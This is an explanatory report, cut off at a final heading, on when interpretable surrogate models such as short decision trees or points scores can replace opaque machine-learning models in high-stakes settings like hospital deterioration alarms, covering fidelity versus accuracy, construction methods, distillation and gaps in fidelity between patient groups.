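# When an interpretable surrogate can replace an opaque model in high-stakes decisions

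## What does it mean to replace an opaque model with an interpretable surrogate?

An interpretable surrogate is a simple predictive model trained to imitate another model whose workings people cannot follow. The surrogate might be a decision tree with a dozen branches, or a score that a nurse adds up on paper, while the original might combine hundreds of measurements. Computer scientists have built surrogates since the 1990s, mostly to get some idea of what the original model does. A more ambitious use is to replace the original, which means switching it off and making decisions with the surrogate instead. Replacement needs the most care where a wrong decision can harm someone's health, take away their liberty or kill them.

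### Opaque and interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a model can be opaque, or a "black box". Some models are too complicated for anyone to comprehend. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications. Other models are opaque because their owners keep them secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that the US justice system uses in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. Anyone planning a surrogate should know which kind of opacity they face, because a short tree may be unable to match a neural network, whereas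 a secret formula may already be simple.

The builders of an interpretable model restrict its form so that the people who need to follow how it reaches an output can do so. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, find no universal agreement on what counts as interpretable, but a few forms are common. The examples here are invented, for an alarm on a hospital ward.

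- A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits settles the case. If the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute, raise the alarm; otherwise, if blood pressure is low and the patient is over 70, raise the alarm; otherwise do nothing.
- A decision tree sorts cases by one test after another until each case lands on a final answer. Patients with low blood oxygen go left, and those among them with a pulse above 110 set off the alarm.
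- A points score adds up small whole numbers. A fast pulse counts two, low oxygen counts three, and the alarm goes off at five.
- A generalised additive model is a sum of curves, one for each variable. The risk is the height of the age curve plus the height of the pulse curve plus the height of the temperature curve.

All of these have real counterparts. Rudin gives a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and the number of past offences, and Vidal and Ferry mention APACHE III, a points score from 1991 for the risk of death in intensive care. But a model's form alone doesn't make it interpretable. No doctor could hold in mind a tree with a thousand final answers. Rudin cites psychological research showing that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. Molnar would reserve the label "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and linear models with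 very few terms, if for anything.

### The hospital alarm

Hospitals already use both interpretable and opaque models to identify deteriorating patients. In England, the standard tool for adults is a points score called NEWS2. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, experts chose its inputs, which are limited to vital signs and exclude age, frailty and laboratory results. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning tools in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, using 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in one US health system. They counted a patient as deteriorating if, within 24 hours of a score, the patient died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care.

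Each tool's result is roughly the chance that it ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. eCART, a proprietary machine-learning model that sums the outputs of many small decision trees, did best at 0.895. NEWS, the earlier version of the English score, reached 0.829 and doesn't need a computer. The Epic Deterioration Index, also proprietary and the most widely available of these tools, reached 0.808. So an opaque model may or may not be accurate enough to be worth copying.

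Now take an invented hospital with an opaque alarm of its own. For each patient the alarm either goes off or stays off. The staff try it on 1,000 past cases whose outcomes they know, and it is right on 920. An engineer then trains a short decision tree on the alarm's outputs. On the same 1,000 cases, the tree gives the same answer as the alarm 950 times. (One assumption is needed. Only 4.6% of the patients in the Edelson study deteriorated, so an alarm that never went off would be right about 95% of the time. The invented test set therefore contains a much larger share of deteriorating patients than a real ward does.)

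The 92% is the alarm's accuracy, meaning how closely its outputs match what happened to the patients. The 95% is the tree's fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the alarm's. Although the 95% is higher, it doesn't measure how accurate the tree's decisions are for patients.

The two percentages do not determine how often the tree is right, because that also depends on how many of the 50 disagreements are cases the alarm got wrong. With a yes-or-no output, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. Compared with the alarm, the tree therefore gains a correct answer on each disagreement where the alarm was wrong and loses one on each of the others.

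| Where the 50 disagreements fall | Cases the tree gets right | Tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All on cases the alarm got right | 920 − 50 = 870 | 87% |
| Spread evenly over all cases (46 and 4) | 920 − 46 + 4 = 878 | 87.8% |
| All on cases the alarm got wrong | 920 + 50 = 970 | 97% |

So a tree with 95% fidelity could be clearly worse or clearly better than the alarm. Even perfect fidelity would not make the tree a good model, because it would repeat all 80 of the alarm's mistakes.

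Fidelity and accuracy are also only loosely related in real measurements. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) reports both for decision trees that copied neural networks. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the tree on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%, which is the tree's fidelity. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, the tree was right on 87.6% of cases but agreed with its network on only 85.7%.

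When a model's output is a number, such as a probability or a price, fidelity needs a different measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists average squared differences and correlations among the options. Many people use R², the share of the variation in the original model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. As Eshbaugh stresses in *Faithful to What?* (2025), fidelity is still agreement with the model, not with the process that produced the data.

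### Explaining, checking and replacing

The hospital could do three different things with its tree, and the 50 disagreements do different damage in each.

It could use the tree as an explanation. The alarm keeps making the decisions, and doctors read the tree to understand roughly how it works. *Annexe 3*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a surrogate in this role, as an understandable proxy that helps people diagnose an opaque system and expose bias in it. Even a rough copy can be useful here. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* likens some surrogates to toy models in science, which give an elementary understanding of a phenomenon without describing it in full. But an imperfect copy also misleads. On the 50 cases where the tree and the alarm disagree, doctors would be reading reasons for a decision the alarm did not make. Even where the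 two outputs match, the tree may use different variables to get there, which is part of Rudin's case against such explanations. The patient still gets the alarm's decision, so any harm from the tree comes from doctors' mistaken beliefs about that decision. For instance, they might dismiss a correct alarm because the tree shows no reason for it.

The hospital could instead keep the alarm in service but have an inspector examine the tree, and treat a finding that the tree is sound as covering the alarm too. Suppose the rule is that no patient with dangerously low oxygen may go without an alarm. An inspector can confirm this for a short tree by following every branch. But the alarm can break the rule by differing from the tree on a single patient, and a fidelity of 95% leaves room for 50 such patients. The verdict is sure to hold for the alarm only if the two models agree on every case the rule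 covers. That agreement can be hard to establish. Vidal and Ferry report that deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees voting together is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in all cases.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes an experiment close to this use. The auditor could send inputs to a medical model and see the outputs, but could not look inside. Each clean model had three copies with planted flaws. The language model's surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126, and an analyst's by 0.186, on the log-odds scale that such models use for risk. For a patient with a 50% risk, those gaps are roughly three and five percentage points. Both are small, but they are averages, so a flaw that greatly affects a small group of patients could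 barely change them.

Finally, the hospital could replace the alarm, switching it off and using the tree instead. The tree would then determine how staff respond to the patients on whom the two disagree. If the disagreements are spread evenly, the old alarm was right and the tree is wrong for 46 of these patients, and the reverse is true for four. Some of the 46 would get a needless visit from a nurse, and others would be deteriorating with no alarm to alert staff.

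Replacement also avoids the problem with the other two uses. Once the tree is the model in service, reading it no longer gives a false picture of how decisions are made, because there is no other model behind them. An inspector's findings about the tree are therefore findings about the model the hospital actually uses. But the tree must then perform well itself, and fidelity is at best indirect evidence that it does. The hospital would want to know how accurate the tree is, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and how it compares with a tree trained directly on patients' outcomes.

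### How copies came to be candidates for the job

In the mid-1990s, neural networks predicted better than decision trees on many tasks, but nobody could read them. Craven and Shavlik wrote a program, TREPAN, to explain these networks, not to replace them. It queried a trained network and grew a decision tree from the answers. In their experiments, they limited the tree to 15 branching points to keep it readable. They wanted to give designers and users grounds for confidence in a network, and to let scientists see what it had learned from the data. Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis centres on TREPAN and treats extracting a readable model as a learning task in its own right. Scoring a surrogate by its agreement with the original model became an established practice, and *Unifying VXAI* lists 34 works that did so, the earliest from 1995.

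A surrogate built to explain an opaque model can easily become a candidate to take over its work, partly because "replace" is used for both. Molnar writes that surrogate models "replace the original model with a simpler model for interpretation", which leaves the opaque model in use. But the same textbook has also suggested that if the surrogate comes very close, one might want it to replace the complex model altogether. It leaves open how close that is, mentioning 50%, 80% and 99% of the variation as possibilities. Insurers have a commercial reason to care about the answer. Using car insurance pricing as its example, the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* asks whether an interpretable surrogate keeps all the predictive power of the opaque model, and whether it might give companies the best of both models.

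In engineering, the term "surrogate model" has a different meaning: a fast approximation of a slow physical simulation. Simulating the air flow around one aircraft wing design can take hours or days, so engineers save time and money by fitting an approximation to a limited number of simulation runs and using it to search for a good design. That approximation does not have to be readable. An interpretable surrogate, by contrast, approximates a model learned from data, and people build it so that they can read it.

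### What makes a decision high-stakes

In this report, a decision is high-stakes when a mistake does severe harm that is hard to reverse and falls on someone other than the model's owner. Some replacements need little caution. For example, if an interpretable surrogate sets a driver's insurance premium too high, the insurer can refund the overcharge.

The definition should include ownership because who owns a model affects who looks for its mistakes. Rudin describes a prisoner who spends extra years in prison because of an error in a complicated risk score, while the company that built the score, which is best placed to find the error, is unaffected. Similarly, a hospital that replaces its alarm may gain a cheaper and more readable system, while its patients bear the risk when the surrogate and the original disagree.

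A missed deterioration meets every part of the definition. The patient may die, and lost hours cannot be made up. Edelson and colleagues cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of first showing signs of deterioration. A single false alarm is much less serious, as it usually takes only some of a nurse's time. Large numbers of false alarms are dangerous too, because staff learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, or because the alarms draw nurses and intensive-care beds away from patients who need them more.

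## How is a surrogate built, and what does it gain from the opaque model?

To copy the hospital's alarm, the engineer needs patients' records to run through it and a way to read its outputs, but doesn't need to know how the alarm works inside or what later happened to the patients.

### From an alarm to a tree

The work takes five steps.

1. Choose the inputs. Records of past patients are the obvious choice, including patients whose outcomes nobody wrote down.
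2. Run the alarm on each record and save its output. If the alarm calculates a risk before it goes off or stays silent, the engineer should save the risk. A patient at 51% and another at 99% look the same in a list of yes-or-no answers.
3. Fit the tree to the saved outputs. The usual algorithm tries every variable and every cut-off, and keeps the single test that best separates the patients who set off the alarm from those who did not. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups.
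4. Limit the tree's size. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as minimising L(g, h) + λR(g). Here h is the opaque model, g is the surrogate, L measures how far apart their outputs are, R measures how complex the surrogate is, and λ sets the price of complexity. If every extra branch costs 0.2 percentage points of agreement, a branch that adds only 0.1 points is not worth having.
5. Measure agreement on patients whose records played no part in the first four steps. A large tree can match the alarm on every record used to build it and still differ from it often on new patients.

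The algorithm in step 3 never revises an early test, so it can miss the best tree of a given size. Slower methods search for the best tree of that size. Vidal and Ferry point out that these methods also work for surrogates if the builder replaces the true outcomes with the opaque model's outputs. For trees trained on true outcomes, they cite several studies in which the full search improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points.

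### Making up extra inputs

As a tree grows, each new test has fewer records to draw on. If each test splits the patients evenly, 1,000 records leave 125 patients per group after three tests and about 16 after six. Someone training a tree on real outcomes has to stop around there or wait for more patients, but someone building a surrogate can make up more patients and run the alarm on them.

TREPAN, a program that Craven and Shavlik wrote in the 1990s, generated extra cases when too few reached a branching point. It drew a value for each variable from an estimate of its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests higher up the branch, and then ran the neural network on the new cases. But drawing the variables one at a time can produce combinations that hardly any real patient has.

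Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, reduced this problem by drawing new inputs from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters fitted to the training data. One cluster might hold young patients with fast pulses and another old patients with low blood pressure, so each made-up patient resembles some group of real ones. At each branching point, their algorithm draws inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies the tests so far, and uses the opaque model's outputs on them to choose the next test. In the companion paper, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), trees built this way had higher fidelity than ordinary trees at every size compared. They also beat an older method that made up inputs and discarded those that didn't fit the branch. That method discarded nearly all its inputs deep in a tree, so it had few new cases to work with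 there.

Made-up inputs improve a surrogate only if they resemble the cases it will be used on. Otherwise, a tree with a limited number of branches may use some of those branches for kinds of patients that never occur in practice.

### Copying a forest exactly

A random forest is an opaque model made of many decision trees that vote on each case, and a builder can copy it exactly without sampling. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to find the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a forest for every possible input. Each tree in the forest compares variables with fixed cut-offs. Together, the cut-offs divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest gives the same output for every input in a box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for each small block of boxes, then combines these into trees for larger blocks until one tree covers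 all possible inputs.

The tests used six datasets and forests of ten trees, with at most eight leaves (final answers) per tree. The table gives the average number of leaves. "Pruned" is a trimmed version of the shallowest exact tree.

| Dataset | Forest, all ten trees | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
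| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Wheat seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |

An exact copy of the forest makes the same decision in every case, so it has 100% fidelity and the same accuracy. On the breast-cancer data, the smallest tree that is an exact copy has 890 leaves, which is too many for anyone to read. On the re-arrest and credit data, an exact copy needs fewer than 40 leaves.

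Much of an exact copy's extra size comes from reproducing the forest's outputs for inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every test that had no training cases on one side. This cut the average tree from 567 leaves to 33, while average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%.

The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training case, because pruning removes only branches that no training case reached. But it can differ from the forest on a new patient who would have followed a removed branch. This must have happened in the breast-cancer tests, where accuracy on new cases fell from 95.3% to 94.6%.

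The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. A faster version keeps the copy exact but produces trees about 20% larger. Vidal and colleagues consider exact copies of neural networks infeasible in most cases. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2026 compromise, developed for shrinking forests, that guarantees identical outputs only in the region containing a chosen share of the real data.

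### How much imitation can add

Suppose the hospital's alarm reports a risk between 0 and 1. Let x be a patient's readings, and let the outcome y be 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. Patients with the same readings can have different outcomes, so let m(x) be their average outcome. If 30% of the patients with readings x deteriorate, m(x) is 0.3. Let g(x) be the prediction of a simple model, such as a small tree.

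The error y − g(x) is the sum of y − m(x), which is chance, and m(x) − g(x), which is the model's distance from the true average. Squaring the sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(y − m(x))(m(x) − g(x)). Among patients with the same readings, m(x) − g(x) is a fixed number and y − m(x) averages zero, so the cross term averages zero as well. That leaves:

average of (y − g(x))² = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − g(x))²

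The first term on the right is noise that no model using these readings can remove, and it is the same for every g. So with unlimited data, training on outcomes selects the simple model closest to m.

Someone building a surrogate g instead minimises the average of (f(x) − g(x))², where f is the opaque model. If f is perfect, it equals m, so this average is the second term above and imitation leads to the same simple model as direct training. If f is imperfect, imitation leads to the simple model closest to f, which may be further from m than the directly trained one.

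With unlimited data, a surrogate can't beat the best directly trained model of its own kind. For example, a ten-leaf tree that copies an excellent neural network can match but not beat the accuracy of the best ten-leaf tree fitted to outcomes. This result holds for squared error and assumes that both models learn from the same mix of patients.

### A surrogate that did worse than direct training

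The derivation also shows how much of an opaque model's error passes to its surrogate. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The best linear copy of f is the best linear approximation to m plus the best linear approximation to f's error. The surrogate therefore includes the part of the error that a linear formula can express and omits the rest.

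Eshbaugh used records of medical insurance costs to compare the two ways of training. A neural network explained 87% of the variation in costs (an R² of 0.87), and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. A linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs copied them well by R² (a fidelity of 0.92), but it explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, less than the linear model fitted directly to them.

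A loss this large is probably not typical. The surrogate leaves 33% of the variation unexplained and the direct model 22%. According to the derivation, the difference of 11 points is the linear part of the network's error. But the network's whole error, including noise, is only 13 points, so about 85% of it would have to be linear in the inputs, as it would be if the network underestimated every cost by the same amount. A linear correction would easily remove such errors and raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is implausibly high for something as unpredictable as medical costs.

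The derivation puts the surrogate's lowest possible figure at 0.65 (0.78 minus the network's 0.13), so the reported 0.67 is close to the worst case. The derivation assumes unlimited data, and chance can widen the gap on a real test set. Eshbaugh reports a single figure for each model and doesn't indicate how much it would vary between runs. The experiment shows that a surrogate with high fidelity can still lose accuracy needlessly, but it gives little indication of how large the loss usually is.

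### Gains when data are scarce

No hospital has unlimited data, and with limited data imitation can help in two ways.

The opaque model's outputs can be less noisy than recorded outcomes. If a leaf holds 20 patients, each with a true risk of 30%, the share who deteriorate will typically differ from 30% by about ten percentage points by chance. A perfect opaque model would output 0.3 for each patient, giving the leaf the right value. The opaque model can also label as many inputs as the engineer likes, including patients whose outcomes are unknown. Both gains depend on the opaque model's predictions being closer to the truth than those the simple model could learn from the same outcomes.

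Machine-learning researchers call this kind of training distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. In 2017 Frosst and Hinton distilled a neural network into a soft decision tree. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the tree as making hierarchical decisions with filters learned from the network's predictions. A filter can weigh many parts of the input at once, which makes such a tree harder to follow than one that tests a single variable at each branch.

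Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, measured how the gain depends on the amount of data. They trained pairs of identical neural networks, one on true labels and the other on the outputs of a teacher that had learned from the full dataset. When the pair trained on a tenth of the images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the network trained on labels got 35.4% of test images right and the one trained on the teacher's outputs got 60.8%. With all the images, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%. Blurring the true labels slightly, without a teacher, gained less than one point at every dataset size, so the benefit came from information in the teacher's outputs.

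Distillation can also make the student less accurate. On a set of 75,750 food photographs, a student trained on the labels reached 81.8% accuracy, while the distilled student reached 75.1%. The teacher was right only 70.8% of the time, and the derivation gives reason to expect this result when data are plentiful and the teacher is poor. On a smaller set of 8,144 car photographs, distillation helped despite a weak teacher. The teacher scored 55.0%, the student trained on labels 70.2% and the distilled student 73.8%.

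These students were neural networks. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tested a simpler kind of student on a hospital task in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. Most US health insurers require hospitals to assign standard codes for each patient's diagnoses and procedures. A neural network with over six million parameters predicted these codes from the text of discharge summaries. The surrogate consisted of 8,922 linear models, one per code, each adding up weights for the words in the summary. They compared it with linear models trained on the true codes. AUC in the table is the same ranking measure used for the early warning tools.

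| Measured against the true codes | Linear, trained on true codes | Linear surrogate | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.596 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| AUC, all predictions pooled | 0.889 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Share correct among the top 8 codes | 0.547 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| Share correct among the top 15 codes | 0.413 | 0.407 | 0.548 |

The surrogate's lead is largest in the first row, where rare and common codes count equally. A likely reason is that the true labels for a rare code are nearly all "no" and give a model little to learn from, while the network's probabilities vary from one summary to the next. The two sets of linear models also used different types of regression, which may explain part of the lead.

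Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that the surrogate could replace the network where explainability matters far more than accuracy. The lower rows of the table show how many of the eight codes ranked highest for a patient are correct on average: between five and six for the network, more than four for the directly trained models, and fewer than four for the surrogate. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute part of the surrogate's shortfall to its outputs, which they had not rescaled into proper probabilities. As things stand, the better choice between the two linear models depends on whether the hospital needs good rankings for every code or a short list of likely codes for each patient.

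### Why copies differ from their teachers

A small tree can't reproduce everything a neural network does, so the two will inevitably disagree on some inputs. But a student model often differs from the teacher it was trained to copy even when a perfect copy is possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100, then trained a second network with the same architecture on its outputs. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights, but training did not find them.

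Stanton and colleagues ruled out the student's capacity, the type of network and the type of data as main causes of the mismatch between student and teacher. Another possibility was that a student could match the teacher on every training input and still differ elsewhere. If so, more inputs should help, and on an easy task they did. With hundreds of thousands of extra images, a student trained to copy a small handwritten-digit classifier agreed with it on over 99% of test cases. On CIFAR-100, artificial extra images raised agreement only modestly. The researchers concluded that optimisation was a key cause, meaning that training produced a student that didn't match the teacher even on its training inputs.

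Closer copies were not always more accurate. When the teacher and student had the same architecture, a student that copied its teacher imperfectly was more accurate than the teacher, and extra images that brought the two into closer agreement lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, students that agreed with it more closely were slightly more accurate.

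Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar split between performance and fidelity in language models. Across 19 tasks, distillation improved the average performance of small models by up to 10%, and that of larger, seven-billion-parameter models by about 1.3%. On mathematics problems, students that agreed more often with their teachers did not reliably score higher, and students that did well often reached their answers by different steps from their teachers'.

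The hospital's engineer can investigate why the tree disagrees with the opaque model by measuring fidelity on both the records used to build the tree and new ones. If fidelity is high on the old records and low on the new, the tree needs to be built from more examples. If it is low on both, either the tree is too small or the algorithm has missed a better tree of the same size. The engineer can find out which by running a full search for the best tree of that size.

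### Borrowing structure instead of outputs

An opaque model can also help design a simple model without supplying the answers. Maidrr, a tool for insurers, partly does this. It calculates how an opaque model's predictions change, on average, as each variable changes, and merges values with similar effects, such as neighbouring ages. It then fits a generalised linear model, which is readable and standard in insurance pricing, to these groups and their most relevant combinations. On six public datasets of claim frequency, the fitted model came close to the opaque model and did better than a plain linear surrogate or a tree.

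TabDistill, a newer method from *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026), takes only a list of variable combinations from the opaque model. It addresses a weakness of generalised additive models, which can't express interactions if they have only a separate curve for each variable. For example, such a model can't show that a fast pulse is more dangerous in old patients than in young ones. Its builder can add a term for age and pulse together, but there are many possible pairs and triples, and each added term makes the model harder to read.

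TabDistill uses a tabular foundation model to choose which combinations of variables to add to an additive model. The foundation model is a large neural network that has trained on huge numbers of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. For each case, TabDistill hides different sets of variables from the network to find the combinations whose joint effect matters most. It adds the few combinations that turn up most often to the additive model, which then trains on the real outcomes.

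Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 small datasets, ranking nine ways of choosing interactions by how well the finished model predicted. On tasks with a numerical outcome, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 (lower is better), against 4.6 for the standard method and 5.2 for one based on rules from random forests. On classification tasks, the ranks were 3.1, 3.8 and 4.3. In a separate comparison of six models on numerical tasks, the foundation model came first at 1.6. The additive model with TabDistill's interactions came second at 2.3, ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque model, at 3.3. Average ranks don't measure whether the differences were large enough to matter in practice.

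This approach avoids the danger in Eshbaugh's experiment. The additive model's curves are fitted to real outcomes, so a systematic error in the foundation model's predictions doesn't carry over into them. If an interaction identified using the foundation model turns out to be useless, the additive model has one unnecessary term. By the definitions used here, the result is a directly trained model, not a surrogate, because it isn't trained to imitate another model.

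### Rules from language models

Language models can contribute general knowledge about what the variables mean, which a small dataset can't supply. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to build decision trees when almost no labelled cases are available. A language model is given the names of the variables and a description of the task, and it writes simple rules such as "age at least 20", each with a confidence score. An ordinary algorithm arranges the rules into a tree, using the few labelled cases to decide which rule goes where. The language model then reviews each path through the tree and changes the final answer if it assigns high confidence to that answer being wrong.

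With two labelled examples per class, these trees classified an average of 75.3% of test cases correctly across eight public datasets. Ordinary decision trees reached 63.7%, logistic regression 67.6%, and the best rival method that used a language model 70.1%. The advantage shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, the trees scored 76.2% and logistic regression 50.5% with three labelled examples in all, but with 48 examples the trees scored 84.0% and logistic regression 85.5%.

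A language model may have seen well-known public datasets during its training, which would inflate these results. In a related test, Qiu and colleagues asked language models to classify cases directly, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers hid the variable names. The names could have helped the models draw on background knowledge or recall memorised data, so the researchers repeated the test on six newer datasets. They also warn that the trees can inherit the language model's biases and call for caution in high-stakes use.

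*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) gives patient data a larger role. Its system, AgentScore, builds checklists in which every item is worth one point. A language model proposes items from descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, without seeing any individual patient's record. Ordinary software tests each item on patient data and discards any that predict poorly or largely duplicate another. A second language-model agent removes items that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles a short checklist and revises it based on further tests on the data. The software sets how many points indicate high risk.

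One of the resulting checklists predicts death from cystic fibrosis and has four items. A patient gets a point for each of the following, and two points mean high risk:

- lung function at least 15% below the best of the past five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value
- lung function at or below 30% of the predicted value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

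On eight prediction tasks from hospital and intensive-care records, AgentScore's checklists had an average AUC of 0.71. Two established methods for building points scores averaged 0.68 and 0.66, and an earlier checklist method averaged 0.62. Logistic regression and decision trees, which are harder to use at a bedside, averaged 0.72 and 0.73. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let a language model write the checklist without the tests on patient data, the average fell to 0.59, so most of the gain over guessing depended on the data.

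AgentScore's checklists were also tested on patients from other institutions. A checklist for predicting deaths in intensive care ranked patients by risk better than SOFA and SAPS-I, which doctors already use. Another, built on data from British cystic fibrosis patients, did better on Canadian patients than common guidelines for lung transplantation. Eighteen clinicians from six countries also compared the checklists with points scores from a rival method. Assuming that both predicted equally well, they preferred to deploy the checklists in 81% of their judgments.

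The main comparison on the eight tasks includes no opaque model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing an alarm like eCART with a checklist. AgentScore also has no safeguard against checklists that work worse for some groups of patients, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say each checklist still needs testing for this.

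## What does a fidelity score leave out?

The hospital's tree agrees with the alarm on 95% of test cases. That figure only loosely limits how accurate the tree can be. It doesn't show which patients the two models disagree on, or whether they use the same information when they agree.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

When the tree is wrong about a patient, either the alarm is wrong too or the two disagree. So the tree's error rate can't exceed the alarm's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The same reasoning works with the models swapped, which means that the tree's error rate can't fall below the alarm's minus the rate of disagreement. The alarm is wrong on 8% of cases and the two disagree on 5%:

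8% − 5% ≤ tree's error rate ≤ 8% + 5%

The tree's error rate is therefore between 3% and 13%. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) uses the same inequality in a proof about misleading explanations.

The range is twice as wide as the rate of disagreement. The engineer would need a tree with 99% fidelity to guarantee, from fidelity alone, that it makes at most one more mistake per hundred patients than the alarm.

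As the earlier table showed, the tree's place in the range depends on which model was right when they disagreed. To find out, the hospital needs real outcomes only for the 50 patients on whom the tree and the alarm disagreed. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't show which is better. Fifty patients is a small sample, however. If the alarm was right about 30 of them and the tree about 20, the tree would be one percentage point less accurate overall, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

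### Where the disagreements fall

A fidelity score counts every disagreement equally. On an ordinary ward, where few patients deteriorate, the alarm might go off for 50 patients in 1,000. A tree that never predicted an alarm would be right about the other 950 and have 95% fidelity. To catch this, the engineer can measure agreement separately for patients who set off the alarm and patients who didn't, which here gives 0% and 100%.

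An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the copy is poor. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test patients have kidney disease and all 50 disagreements are among them. The tree then matches the alarm for all 900 other patients but disagrees with it for half of those with kidney disease.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in four real datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each dataset, then applied four explanation methods to these models. Two of the methods, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), were surrogates for the whole model. The other two, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time with a simple linear model.

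The table shows how well the two kinds of surrogate matched the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement. "Worst group" is how far agreement for the worst-served group fell below the overall average, and "between groups" is the average difference in agreement between pairs of groups.

| What the model predicted | Groups compared | Tree: worst group | Tree: between groups | GAM: worst group | GAM: between groups |
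|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 11.5 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Re-arrest | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The fidelity gaps between groups reached about seven points on the bar-exam data and ranged from about half a point to three and a half points elsewhere. LIME had a larger gap in one case, 20.6 points between men and women on the income data. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so an engineer who checks only the smallest groups may miss it.

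Balagopalan and colleagues investigated several possible causes of the gaps in agreement between groups. One was that other variables carry information about a person's group. When they rebuilt the intensive-care models using only ten variables that revealed almost nothing about sex, the gaps fell to at most 0.6 points. Bias in the original model also seemed to contribute. After they retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more alike, the tree's gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, the network performed worse, and a seven-point gap remained in how well the tree reproduced the network's ranking of students. Small trees that used fewer variables sometimes had larger gaps. Giving each group equal weight in the tree's training data did not reliably reduce the gaps.

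A follow-up paper, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), used simulated data to create one problem at a time. Fidelity gaps between groups widened when the training data lacked part of one group's range, when the same measurements implied different outcomes in different groups, and when the model lacked a variable that affected the outcome. The effects were larger for neural networks than for linear models. On the real income data, the second and third problems had similar effects. The paper focused on LIME, so it is weaker evidence about a single tree that copies the whole model.

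Even equal fidelity in every group doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the opaque model raises an alarm for 20% of men and 20% of women in a test set with 500 of each. The surrogate tree adds alarms for 25 men, drops them for 25 women, and otherwise matches the model. Its fidelity is 95% for both sexes, but it raises an alarm for 25% of men and 15% of women. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, a surrogate changes the difference between two groups' alarm rates by exactly the difference between its average errors in imitating the model in each group, where an added alarm counts as +1 and a dropped one as −1.

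### Fidelity over which cases?

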